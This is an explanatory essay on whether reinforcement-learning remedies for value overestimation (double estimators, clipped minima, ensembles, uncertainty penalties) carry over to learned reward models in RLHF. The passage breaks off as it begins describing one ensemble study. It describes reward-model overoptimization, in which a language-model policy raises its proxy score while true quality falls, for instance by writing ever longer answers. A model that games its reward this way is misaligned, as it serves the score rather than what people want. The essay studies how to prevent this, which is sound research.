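# Do remedies for value overestimation in reinforcement learning work on learned reward models?

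## Value estimates, reward models and the error that maximizing exposes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The state then changes. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Many methods, called value-based methods, train the agent to predict how much reward each action will bring in the long run. The agent then tends to choose the action with the highest prediction.

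Developers of language models also use reinforcement learning, but they have to build the reward themselves because the environment provides no score for a helpful answer. They collect human judgments about which of two responses is better, fit a model (the reward model) to those judgments, and train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

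Value-based reinforcement learning and language-model training with a reward model both replace what people care about with a learned, imperfect score, then search for the option with the highest score. The search finds good options but also options whose scores happen to be too high, so the winner's score tends to be too high even when scores are correct on average across all options. Researchers in value-based reinforcement learning call this overestimation. The corresponding problem in language-model training is overoptimization, the stage at which a policy's reward-model score still rises while its true quality falls.

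### Value estimates and bootstrapped targets

A value estimate, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), predicts the total future reward from taking action a in state s. This total is normally discounted, meaning that a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards more the further ahead they lie. In a small problem, the agent can keep its estimates in a table with one entry for each state-action pair. Larger problems have too many pairs for a table, so a neural network called the critic produces the estimates instead.

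Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, improves the estimates one step at a time. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in a new state s′. It then moves Q(s, a) a small distance toward this target:

target = r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent's estimates for the three actions available in the new state are 4, 5 and 7. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3. If the old estimate was 6 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 6.13.

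Most of that target is itself an estimate, so it is called a bootstrapped target. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn from every step without waiting for the episode to end, but an error in one state's estimate spreads to the estimates for the states that lead to it. If the estimates are stored in a table, every state-action pair is visited often enough and the learning rates are suitable, Q-learning converges to the true optimal values. Q-learning with a neural network has no such guarantee, and even with a table the agent must act on its estimates long before they converge.

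### The bias of the maximum

The maximum in the target causes the upward error. Suppose three actions are each truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from the standard normal distribution. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the three averages about 0.85. An agent that picks the action with the largest estimate and takes that estimate as the action's value therefore overestimates it by about 0.85 on average.

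Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for decision analysts, who rank projects by estimated value and recommend the one at the top. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for options with equal true values:

| Number of options | Average excess of the highest estimate, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
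| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

The excess grows with the number of options, but at a diminishing rate. It is also proportional to the noise, so doubling the errors doubles every figure in the table.

The bias can never be downward. To prove this, we compare the option with the highest estimate (the winner) with the option that has the highest true value (the best option). The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. So the winner's error, its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as the best option's error. Since the estimates are unbiased, the best option's error averages zero, so the winner's error must average zero or more. This proof doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed or independent.

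The size of the bias depends on how far apart the options' true values are and how their errors are correlated. The bias is largest when the true values are equal, because then the errors alone determine which option has the highest estimate. As the true values move apart, the best option is chosen more often because of its true value, and the bias shrinks. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to the article, replaced faulty simulation results for this case but kept that conclusion. Ben-Haim's notes illustrate the effect of correlation with two equally good options, each of which the analyst estimates too high or too low by a fixed amount with equal chance. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate exceeds the true value by half the fixed amount on average. If the errors are always the same, they don't affect which option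 is chosen, so the chosen option's estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, and the bias disappears.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) showed that the highest estimate can be too high even without random noise, so more careful measurement may not remove the error. The paper proved that if m actions have the same true value, and the errors sum to zero with a mean square of C, then the highest estimate exceeds the truth by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whatever produced the errors. It also fitted polynomials to exact samples of a known value function, using a different set of sample points for each of ten actions. The highest of the ten curves lay above the truth almost everywhere. Polynomials flexible enough to pass through every sample were less accurate between the samples, and the overestimation there was larger. A reward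 model is also a flexible function that developers fit to a limited set of examples.

Bootstrapping can then turn a small bias into a huge one. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) tests Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets and one action, walking away, that ends the game for $0. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a learning rate that decayed more slowly, the range was $9.58 to $9.64. Every bet leads back to the same state, so each update added the upward error of a maximum over 171 estimates to a target that earlier maxima had already inflated. An error of the same size for every action would have left their ranking intact, but the estimate for walking away stayed at its correct value of $0, so the best action ranked last.

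Overestimation also happens outside toy problems. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver examined DQN, a deep version of Q-learning that had reached human-level scores on many Atari video games. They compared its value estimates during training with the discounted reward that the finished policies then collected. In the six games they plotted, the estimates ended up consistently, and sometimes vastly, above the true values. In the two games with the most extreme overestimation, the agent's score dropped when the overestimation began.

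DQN takes an explicit maximum over a short list of actions, but many other systems, including the usual ones for training language models, do not. In an actor-critic method, one network, the actor, chooses the action, and another, the critic, estimates its value. Training adjusts the actor in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved that under mild assumptions these adjustments also produce overestimation. They measured it in two simulated walking tasks by comparing the critic's average estimate with the average return over 1,000 episodes. They also described a feedback loop in which a poor action with an inflated estimate becomes more likely at the next policy update, and the inflated estimate then enters later targets.

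No correction can remove the problem completely. As Waltz (2022) notes, statisticians showed decades ago that for various distributions no unbiased estimator of the highest expected value exists. A method that reduces the upward bias must therefore accept some other error, often a downward bias.

### Training a reward model on preference pairs

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, so that the network maps a prompt x and a response y to a score r(x, y). Each training example compares two responses to the same prompt, with a label showing which one an annotator preferred.

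To connect scores with labels, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers response y to response y′ at

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

Equal scores give each response a 50% probability of being preferred, while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response 73% and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the label. This loss is 0.13 when the model scores the preferred response two points higher than the other and 2.13 when it scores it two points lower, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

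The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every score would change neither the predictions nor the choice between responses. The labels are also noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%, and its reward models picked the preferred response in 60 to 75% of held-out comparisons. A model with that accuracy can still be useful for telling good responses from bad ones on average, but it makes many errors that a search for high-scoring responses can find.

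### Optimizing against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. This has the same structure as the example of the three actions, with responses in place of actions and reward-model scores in place of estimates.

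Researchers describe how hard such a procedure optimizes by how far it moves the distribution of responses away from the starting policy. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities. For best-of-n it has a closed form,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat. The formula follows from a short calculation if no two responses tie. Let u be the share of the starting policy's responses that score below a given response. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of that response by n × u^(n−1), because all n − 1 rivals must score lower and any of the n draws could be the winner. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the winning response log u averages −1/n, which gives the result.

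Best-of-n moves a policy 1.4 nats with ten samples, 5.9 with a thousand, and about 8.4 with 12,500, the most that Coste and colleagues used. Each further nat requires almost three times as many samples, so best-of-n takes a lot of compute long before it can move a policy very far.

The other common method changes the weights of the language model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that has the model write responses, obtains their scores, and makes high-scoring responses a little more probable, with limits on how much the policy can change in any one update. Over thousands of updates PPO can travel much further from the starting policy than best-of-n can. Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty from the score:

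reward = r(x, y) − β × log(new probability of y / starting probability of y)

β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a response that training has made twenty times as probable loses 0.3 points. The penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the starting policy, regardless of how good its responses are. It is used because the reward model learned from responses of the kind the starting policy writes and may be unreliable on others.

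### The measured rise and fall

Developers had seen overoptimization many times before anyone measured it carefully, because measuring it requires true scores for a very large number of responses, and human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treating its scores as true. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score along the way.

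The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

In these curves, α and β are constants fitted to each setup, and β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline came later. The form of the best-of-n curve was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it still held when checked at n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

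Gao and colleagues also found that training on more comparisons helped, but proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 hardly beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. PPO moved much further from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did for the same change in score, so equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimization across the two methods. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It acted like stopping the run early, although Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

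They also calculated how much of the pattern the bias of the maximum could explain. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises the gold score and the noise in proportion to their variances. If both have a variance of 1, the best of ten responses by proxy score averages about 2.2 above the mean on the proxy but only about 1.1 above it on the gold score, and this gap is the optimizer's curse. Under this model the gold score still rises whenever the proxy score does, only more slowly, so the model can explain a disappointing gain but not the fall. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, such as answers that keep getting longer because length had correlated with quality in the examples.

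The experiment dates from October 2022 and used models of the GPT-3 family, but the design is still in use. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated it in September 2026 with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons, to study how the amount of preference data limits what optimization can achieve. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as much data therefore supports only about 2.3 more nats of optimization. This law fit their experiments with an R² between 97 and 99%. The theory behind it treats a response as a draw from a normal distribution and training as a choice among such draws based on noisy comparisons, which is close to the textbook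 example of the three actions.

A gold model is a convenient but limited substitute for the truth. It is a neural network much like the proxies, and Gao and colleagues listed correlation between reward models among the reasons their synthetic results might not transfer to human judges. Their setup also leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they really want. The results do show that optimizing against a learned score can first improve quality and then undo that improvement, in a regular way that researchers can measure.

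A Q-learning agent maximizes a critic's estimates, and a language-model policy maximizes a reward model's scores. Since 2010, value-based reinforcement learning has had remedies for the overestimation that results from maximizing learned estimates. Do they also work on reward models?

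## How value-based reinforcement learning corrects overestimation

Q-learning overestimates values because it uses the same estimates to choose the next action and to value it. The oldest remedy uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it. Later remedies take the lowest of several estimates, or subtract a penalty where the estimates disagree. Nearly all of these remedies work only if the estimators make different errors, and much of the research since 2010 has been about how to make the errors differ and what drawbacks that has.

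### One estimator chooses, another supplies the value

Van Hasselt called the pair a double estimator and built Double Q-learning on it. The agent keeps two tables of value estimates, Q_A and Q_B, and after each step it picks one of them at random to update. If it picks Q_A, the target is

target = r + γ × Q_B(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the largest Q_A(s′, a′)

If it picks Q_B, the tables swap roles. Each experience updates only one table, so the two tables' errors come from separate samples.

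In the earlier example of three actions worth 0, the largest estimate in table A still averages 0.85. But A's errors are independent of B's, so B's estimate for the action A chose averages 0, with no upward bias. In general, if the errors are independent and each estimate is unbiased, B's estimate for whichever action A chose equals that action's true value on average.

The action that table A ranks first may not be the best one, which can bias the double estimator downward. Van Hasselt proved that the estimator's average never exceeds the value of the best action, and falls below it whenever A sometimes chooses a worse action. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, again with standard normal errors. Table A ranks the worse action first 24% of the time, so the double estimate averages 0.76, which is 0.24 too low. The ordinary maximum averages 1.20, which is 0.20 too high. In this example,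 the double estimator replaces an upward error with a slightly larger downward one. It does best when the actions are equally good, because A then cannot choose a worse one. The ordinary maximum does worst in that same case.

The example favors the double estimator because it gives each table as much data as the single table had. If the two tables split the same data, the variance of each estimate doubles, table A picks the worse action 31% of the time, and the estimate is 0.31 too low. In the experiments, however, the agent still used all its data to choose actions by averaging the two tables, and van Hasselt argued that Double Q-learning is therefore no less data-efficient than Q-learning.

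On the roulette problem, where Q-learning valued losing bets at more than $20, Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster. It showed no significant underestimation, as the theory predicts when nearly all the bets are worth the same. A second test used a small grid in which every ordinary step gave a reward of −12 or +10 at random and reaching the goal gave +5. The best route takes five actions, and the true value of the starting state is about 0.36. After 10,000 steps, Double Q-learning's estimate of that value was not much closer than Q-learning's, but Double Q-learning collected far more reward per step because its errors did less damage to its choice of actions.

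### The same idea with neural networks

DQN already keeps a second network. This target network is a copy of the critic that stays frozen for thousands of steps, so that the training targets don't shift with every update. Van Hasselt and colleagues used it as the second estimator and called the result Double DQN:

target = r + γ × Q_old(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the largest Q_current(s′, a′)

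The change adds no network and almost no computation, but an old copy of a network makes many of the same errors as the current one. Van Hasselt and colleagues acknowledged that the two networks were not fully decoupled. Right after each update of the copy, the two are identical and the method is ordinary Q-learning again. A tuned version therefore updated the copy a third as often.

DQN overestimated values in all 49 Atari games tested. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% and the mean from 241% to 330%. When each test began from a position in a human player's game, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%, and to 116.7% with the tuned version. The untuned comparison used settings chosen for DQN, so if anything it should understate the gain. The effect varied widely between games. The score rose from 17% to 397%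 in Double Dunk but fell from 63% to 21% in Centipede. DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its values, so some overestimation is harmless.

A decade later, *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) measured the effect of the leftover dependence. Double DQN still overestimated in all but one of 57 Atari games. The paper's own algorithm is closer to the original Double Q-learning. It trains two value estimators on different batches of experience, and each one values the actions that the other chooses. The estimators share their hidden layers but have separate output layers. This version overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and played better in 47. Its aggregate score was 31% higher, and training ran 11% slower.

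Nagarajan and colleagues then made the estimators more independent. Using two separate networks reduced the estimates much further, often causing underestimation, but the gain over Double DQN shrank to 23%. On a subset of 11 games, they also gave each estimator its own store of experience, as the original algorithm requires. Overestimation fell again, but the agent with separate networks played substantially worse. Shared layers help the networks learn useful features of the game, and separate stores leave each network with less data. The agent with the least overestimation was therefore not the best player. Fifteen years after the first double estimator, researchers still have to balance making the estimators' errors independent against helping the networks learn well.

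### The lower of two critics

Double DQN barely helps in actor-critic methods. The actor changes slowly, so the current critic and its old copy give almost the same values for its actions. In the two walking tasks where Fujimoto and colleagues measured overestimation, an actor-critic version of Double DQN overestimated about as much as DDPG, the standard method they started from. A version of Double Q-learning with two actors and two critics reduced the overestimation but did not eliminate it.

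They attributed the remaining bias to the fact that the critics "are not entirely independent". Each critic's training targets contain the other's estimates, and both learn from the same store of experience. In some states the second critic's estimate is therefore even higher than that of the critic it is supposed to correct. The remedy they proposed is to use whichever estimate is lower, the clipped minimum:

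target = r + γ × min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)), where a′ is the actor's action in s′

Both critics train toward this target, while the actor trains against Q₁ alone. The target never exceeds the one Q₁ would supply alone, however similar the critics are, so dependence between them can make the correction too small but cannot add to the overestimation.

Taking the minimum introduces a downward bias. If two unbiased estimates of the same value have independent standard normal errors X and Y, the smaller error is (X + Y − |X − Y|)/2. The sum X + Y averages 0, and |X − Y| averages 2/√π, or about 1.13, because X − Y is normal with variance 2. The smaller error therefore averages −1/√π, or about −0.56. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, this average becomes −√((1 − ρ)/π), which is about −0.25 at a correlation of 0.8 and 0 when the errors are identical.

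The −0.56 applies to an action that neither critic chose. If critic 1 chose the action, the upward bias from choosing it offsets part of the downward bias. In the example with three equal actions, critic 1's estimate of its favorite averages 0.85, and critic 2's estimate of the same action averages 0. The higher of these two estimates is the largest of four independent errors, which averages 1.03, so the lower one averages 0.85 − 1.03 = −0.18. The corresponding averages are 0.85 for Q-learning and 0 for Double Q-learning.

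Fujimoto and colleagues accepted the underestimation caused by taking the minimum of the critics' estimates because the actor avoids undervalued actions, so underestimates spread less than overestimates. They also pointed out that the minimum is lower where the estimates are noisier, which steers the policy toward states with reliable estimates.

Besides using the clipped minimum, their full algorithm, TD3, updates the actor less often than the critics and adds a little noise to the action in the target. In the two walking tasks, the clipped minimum greatly reduced the gap between the critic's estimates and the real returns. Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much it contributed to performance by removing it or replacing it with one of the older remedies. The table gives average returns over ten runs in four tasks where a simulated body has to move forward.

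| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 with the clipped minimum | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without it | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double Q-learning instead | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN instead | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

The clipped minimum improved returns substantially in three tasks but not in HalfCheetah. When the researchers added it to their baseline without TD3's other changes, the return in Ant rose from 564 to 3,819, but in HalfCheetah it fell from 8,401 to 6,470. The method requires training one more critic. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), another widely used algorithm, soon included the clipped minimum too.

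### More than two critics

Maxmin Q-learning, which Lan and colleagues introduced in 2020, extends the minimum to any number of critics in tasks with a short list of actions. It gives each action the lowest of N estimates, then takes the maximum of those:

target = r + γ × the largest, over actions a′, of min(Q₁(s′, a′), …, Q_N(s′, a′))

N then controls the bias. The table shows how strongly, using averages over independent standard normal errors. The middle column gives the lowest of N estimates for one action whose true value is 0. The right-hand column gives the maximum of those lowest estimates over three such actions, which the Maxmin target uses.

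| Critics | One action | Best of three actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | +0.85 |
| 2 | −0.56 | +0.13 |
| 3 | −0.85 | −0.22 |
| 5 | −1.16 | −0.61 |
| 10 | −1.54 | −1.06 |

Taking the minimum over more critics lowers the value estimate. In this example, two critics leave a small upward bias, three produce a downward bias, and no number of critics gives exactly zero bias. Larger ensembles usually give better estimates, but here they also make the target more pessimistic, whether or not the task requires it.

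REDQ (Randomized Ensembled Double Q-learning) separates the size of the ensemble from the strength of the pessimism. It trains a pool of critics, draws a small random subset for each update, and takes the minimum over that subset only:

target = r + γ × min of Q_i(s′, a′) over the critics i in the random subset

If the subset has two critics and their errors are independent, the downward bias for a given action is the same −0.56 as with only two critics, however large the pool is. Different updates use different pairs, so every critic contributes to the targets over time. The formula still works only if the two critics in each pair make different errors.

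Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, objected to the minimum on two grounds. It offers only coarse control, since nobody can take the minimum over two and a half critics, and it throws away every estimate except the lowest. In their alternative, truncated quantile critics, each critic predicts a distribution of possible returns, which it represents as 25 equally likely values. The algorithm pools the values from five critics, sorts all 125, discards the highest few and uses the rest:

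targets = r + γ × z, for each value z that remains after the highest ones are gone

These targets also include SAC's usual bonus for varied actions. Discarding two values per critic removes the top 8% of the pool. The value estimate is the average of the remaining values, so it falls further when the predicted returns are more spread out. The method can work even with one critic, because the spread comes from the predicted randomness of the returns and not only from disagreement between critics. It assumes that overestimation is concentrated in the upper tail of those predictions. Kuznetsov and colleagues acknowledged that researchers know little about how this kind of randomness relates to overestimation. The method would lower the estimate for an action whose returns really are high but variable, just as it would for an action whose estimate is inflated.

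The first test of truncation used a problem with one state and noisy rewards, where the true values could be calculated. Truncation gave a smaller bias and a smaller error variance than either the average or the minimum of several critics. It also outperformed TD3 and SAC on five simulated movement tasks. On Humanoid, the hardest of these, its average return was 9,540, against 7,760 for SAC and 5,400 for TD3. The bias correction does not explain all of the improvement, because the new critics were also larger, and predicting distributions improved the results before any truncation. Training the five critics took more than three times as long as training SAC's two smaller ones.

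The best number of values to discard per critic was five in Hopper, two in Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, and zero in HalfCheetah, where TD3 had also done better without its correction. Kuznetsov and colleagues found these numbers by running the trained policies in the simulator and recording the real returns. They could not have determined how much pessimism each task needed from the value estimates alone.

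### Penalties for disagreement when the data are fixed

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot try anything new. An agent that can act will sooner or later take an action it overestimates, receive the real reward and lower its estimate. An offline agent never gets this correction for actions that the data lack, so researchers often build in pessimism: the agent acts on deliberately low estimates where the data say little. One way to do this is an uncertainty penalty, which lowers the estimate where an ensemble of critics disagrees:

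penalized estimate = mean of the critics' estimates − λ × their standard deviation

λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula assumes that the critics disagree most where their estimates are most wrong.

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, argued that most methods applied this idea at the wrong point. The usual practice was to compute one low target from the whole ensemble and train every critic toward it, much as TD3 does with its minimum:

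shared target = r + γ × (mean − standard deviation of the critics' estimates for s′, a′)

They proposed that each critic should instead learn from its own estimates, with the penalty applied only afterwards, when the actor uses the critics to improve the policy:

independent target for critic i = r + γ × Q_i(s′, a′)

With independent targets, each critic's errors carry through its own chain of bootstrapped targets, so the critics' final spread includes the disagreement accumulated along the way. With shared targets, the spread reflects only the disagreement added by one round of fitting, because every update fits all the critics to the same target. The long-run penalty is then a weighted sum of these one-round spreads. Some weights can be negative, because fitting a lower target in one place can raise a network's prediction elsewhere.

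Suppose the estimate in state 1 depends on the estimate in state 2 with a weight of −0.5, and the one-round spreads in the two states are 1 and 3. With shared targets, the penalty in state 1 is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. Because this penalty is negative, it raises the estimate above what it would be with no pessimism. With independent targets, each critic's error in state 1 is its own one-round error there minus half its error in state 2. The penalty is the standard deviation of this error across the critics, so it cannot be negative. If the errors in the two states are independent, the penalty is √(1 + 2.25), or about 1.8.

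Ghasemipour and colleagues derived the two penalties mathematically for infinitely wide neural networks, in which the critics differ only in their random starting weights. They then ran 1,000 simulations with linear critics and small random datasets. After they set aside the runs in which the estimates might diverge, 221 runs contained at least one bonus where shared targets should have given a penalty. The problem can therefore occur without a specially constructed example, but the datasets were artificial, so the count does not measure how often it occurs in practice.

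The harder test was a set of navigation tasks from the D4RL benchmark. The data show a simulated four-legged robot following arbitrary routes through a maze, and the agent has to combine pieces of these routes into a path from one corner to the opposite one. The only reward comes at the goal, and a score of 100 means the robot reaches it every time. The table compares independent targets with two earlier offline methods, conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning (IQL), using the scores that their developers reported. "Play" and "diverse" are two ways of collecting the data.

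| Maze and data | CQL | IQL | 4 independent critics | 64 independent critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Shared targets failed completely on these mazes with both 4 and 64 critics, although the code for shared and independent targets differed by only two lines. On easier movement tasks, four critics with a shared minimum did as well as four with independent targets. With 64 critics, the shared minimum did much worse in 7 of the 12 settings, while the independent version held steady. Growing underestimation from the shared minimum would explain the drop.

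The maze scores come from the best settings for each task, which included a λ of 4 or 8. A penalty of eight standard deviations is very large, given that an ordinary 95% interval extends about two from the mean. The critics' spread may have been larger in the right places, but it did not accurately measure the size of their errors. In most of the mazes, the best settings also included a term, similar to the one in CQL, that lowers the estimates for the policy's own actions relative to those in the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues found such a term necessary on some other tasks where the data covered only a narrow range of behavior, such as recordings of an expert. If the data contain no bad actions, the critics cannot learn from them that an action is bad, and their disagreement is a poor guide to their errors.

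The large ensemble was also slow: training with 64 separate networks ran at about a tenth of the speed of training with one. An ensemble with a shared body and 64 separate output layers ran at 88% of the single network's speed, but it and two other designs meant to save computation failed on the mazes with most settings. Shared layers had worked better than separate networks in the Atari games, possibly because an Atari agent can correct a bad estimate by playing, while an offline agent depends on the critics' disagreement to detect one.

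Training separate networks does not guarantee that they will disagree. EDAC (Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic), which An and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a minimum over the ensemble and adds a term to the training loss that pushes the critics apart:

loss = usual critic loss + η × average similarity between the critics' gradients with respect to the action

A critic's gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the action would raise its estimate fastest, and η sets the strength of the extra term. If every critic has the same gradient at a recorded action, a small step away from that action changes all their estimates by the same amount, so their disagreement does not grow and the minimum gives no extra protection against the unfamiliar action. If the gradients point in different directions, at least one critic's estimate tends to fall or to rise less than the others',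 which keeps the minimum low. EDAC therefore creates disagreement near the data rather than relying on random starting weights to produce it. But this disagreement is partly artificial, and a critic that differs because of the extra term is not necessarily more accurate. EDAC also keeps the shared targets that Ghasemipour and colleagues criticized.

### What each remedy assumes

Each formula in this table replaces the ordinary maximum in Q-learning's target, except the one for the uncertainty penalty, which gives the estimate that the actor maximizes.

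| Remedy | Formula | Assumption about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | Q_B(s′, a*), with a* the best action under Q_A | The second estimator's error is independent of the error that made the first choose a* |
| Double DQN | Q_old(s′, a*), with a* the best action under Q_current | An older copy of the network makes sufficiently different errors |
| Clipped minimum (TD3) | min(Q₁, Q₂) | The critics rarely overestimate the same action by the same amount, and underestimation does less harm |
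| Maxmin Q-learning | largest over actions of min(Q₁, …, Q_N) | The critics' errors differ, and some N roughly cancels the upward bias |
| REDQ | min over a random subset of the critics | Even a small subset contains critics with different errors |
| Truncated quantile critics | pooled predictions without the highest values | Overestimation is concentrated in the upper tail of the predicted returns |
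| Uncertainty penalty with independent targets | mean − λ × standard deviation | Critics disagree most where their estimates are most wrong |
| EDAC | min over all critics, trained to have different gradients | Forced disagreement near the data exposes errors on unfamiliar actions |

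## The view that the remedies carry over

On this view, overestimation in value-based reinforcement learning and overoptimization in RLHF are the same problem, because both come from maximizing a noisy estimate. Pessimism over several estimators should therefore help with both. In RLHF, developers would train several reward models and give a response a low reward if the models' scores for it differ widely.

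In some ways reward models look like the easier case. Developers fit them to preference labels rather than bootstrapped targets, so a score that is too low doesn't lower other scores, as can happen with value estimates. The overall level of the scores also doesn't matter. If the lowest of five reward-model scores is too low by the same amount for every response, no response gains an advantage.

RLHF also resembles offline reinforcement learning, where pessimism is most common. Developers usually collect the preference labels first, train the reward model, and then leave it fixed while the policy changes. If the policy produces a response with an inflated score, no new label corrects the score.

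An ensemble is also easier to build than a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are less prone to overoptimization, but they need larger pretrained models to start from. Coste and colleagues pointed out that an ensemble only requires fine-tuning several copies of an existing model.

### Three rules for combining scores

Coste and colleagues compared three ways of turning the scores r₁, …, r_k from k reward models into a single reward:

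mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

ensemble minimum = min(r₁, …, r_k)

uncertainty penalty = mean − λ × variance of the scores

The ensemble minimum, also called worst-case optimization (WCO), applies TD3's rule for two critics to k reward models. The uncertainty penalty is also called uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) when it uses variance to measure spread.

Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt:

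| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalty with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5, 4, 3, 2, −1 | 2.6 | −1 | 0.48 |

B's scores differ from their mean by 2.4, 1.4, 0.4, −0.6 and −3.6. The squared differences average 4.24, so the penalty is 2.12 and B's reward falls from 2.6 to 0.48. A policy trained on the mean learns to write B, while one trained on either of the other rewards learns to write A. With the penalty, A has the higher reward for any λ above about 0.14.

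A is the right choice if B's four higher scores are inflated and the −1 is accurate. If B is really worth 3 and the fifth model is wrong, pessimism rejects the better response. Its supporters accept that loss because heavy optimization pushes a policy toward responses with inflated scores. When one model scores such a response much lower, the high scores are more suspect than they would be for a response picked at random.

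Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces noise, although it does not make the estimate pessimistic. If five models have independent standard normal errors, the error of their mean has a standard deviation of 0.45. The highest-scoring of ten equally good responses is then overrated by 0.69 on average, against 1.54 with one model. The minimum of the five scores is noisier than their mean, with a standard deviation of 0.67, so it has no advantage if the models are equally uncertain about every response. It helps when their uncertainty varies. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on familiar responses and 2 on unfamiliar ones, the minimum is on average 0.58 too low for familiar responses and 2.33 too low for unfamiliar ones. This difference steers the policy toward familiar responses, which the models score more accurately.

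The minimum and the penalty only make sense if the models score on a common scale. Because the zero point of each model's scores is arbitrary, one model could score every response ten points lower than the others. It would then nearly always give the lowest score, and the ensemble would behave like that one model. The penalty also depends on the unit of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a weight that works for one ensemble may be far too strong for another.

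### A test with a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in language models. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues but used open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers had trained on human preferences. The gold model labelled 46,000 pairs of responses from the starting policy. In the main experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of these labels at random to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

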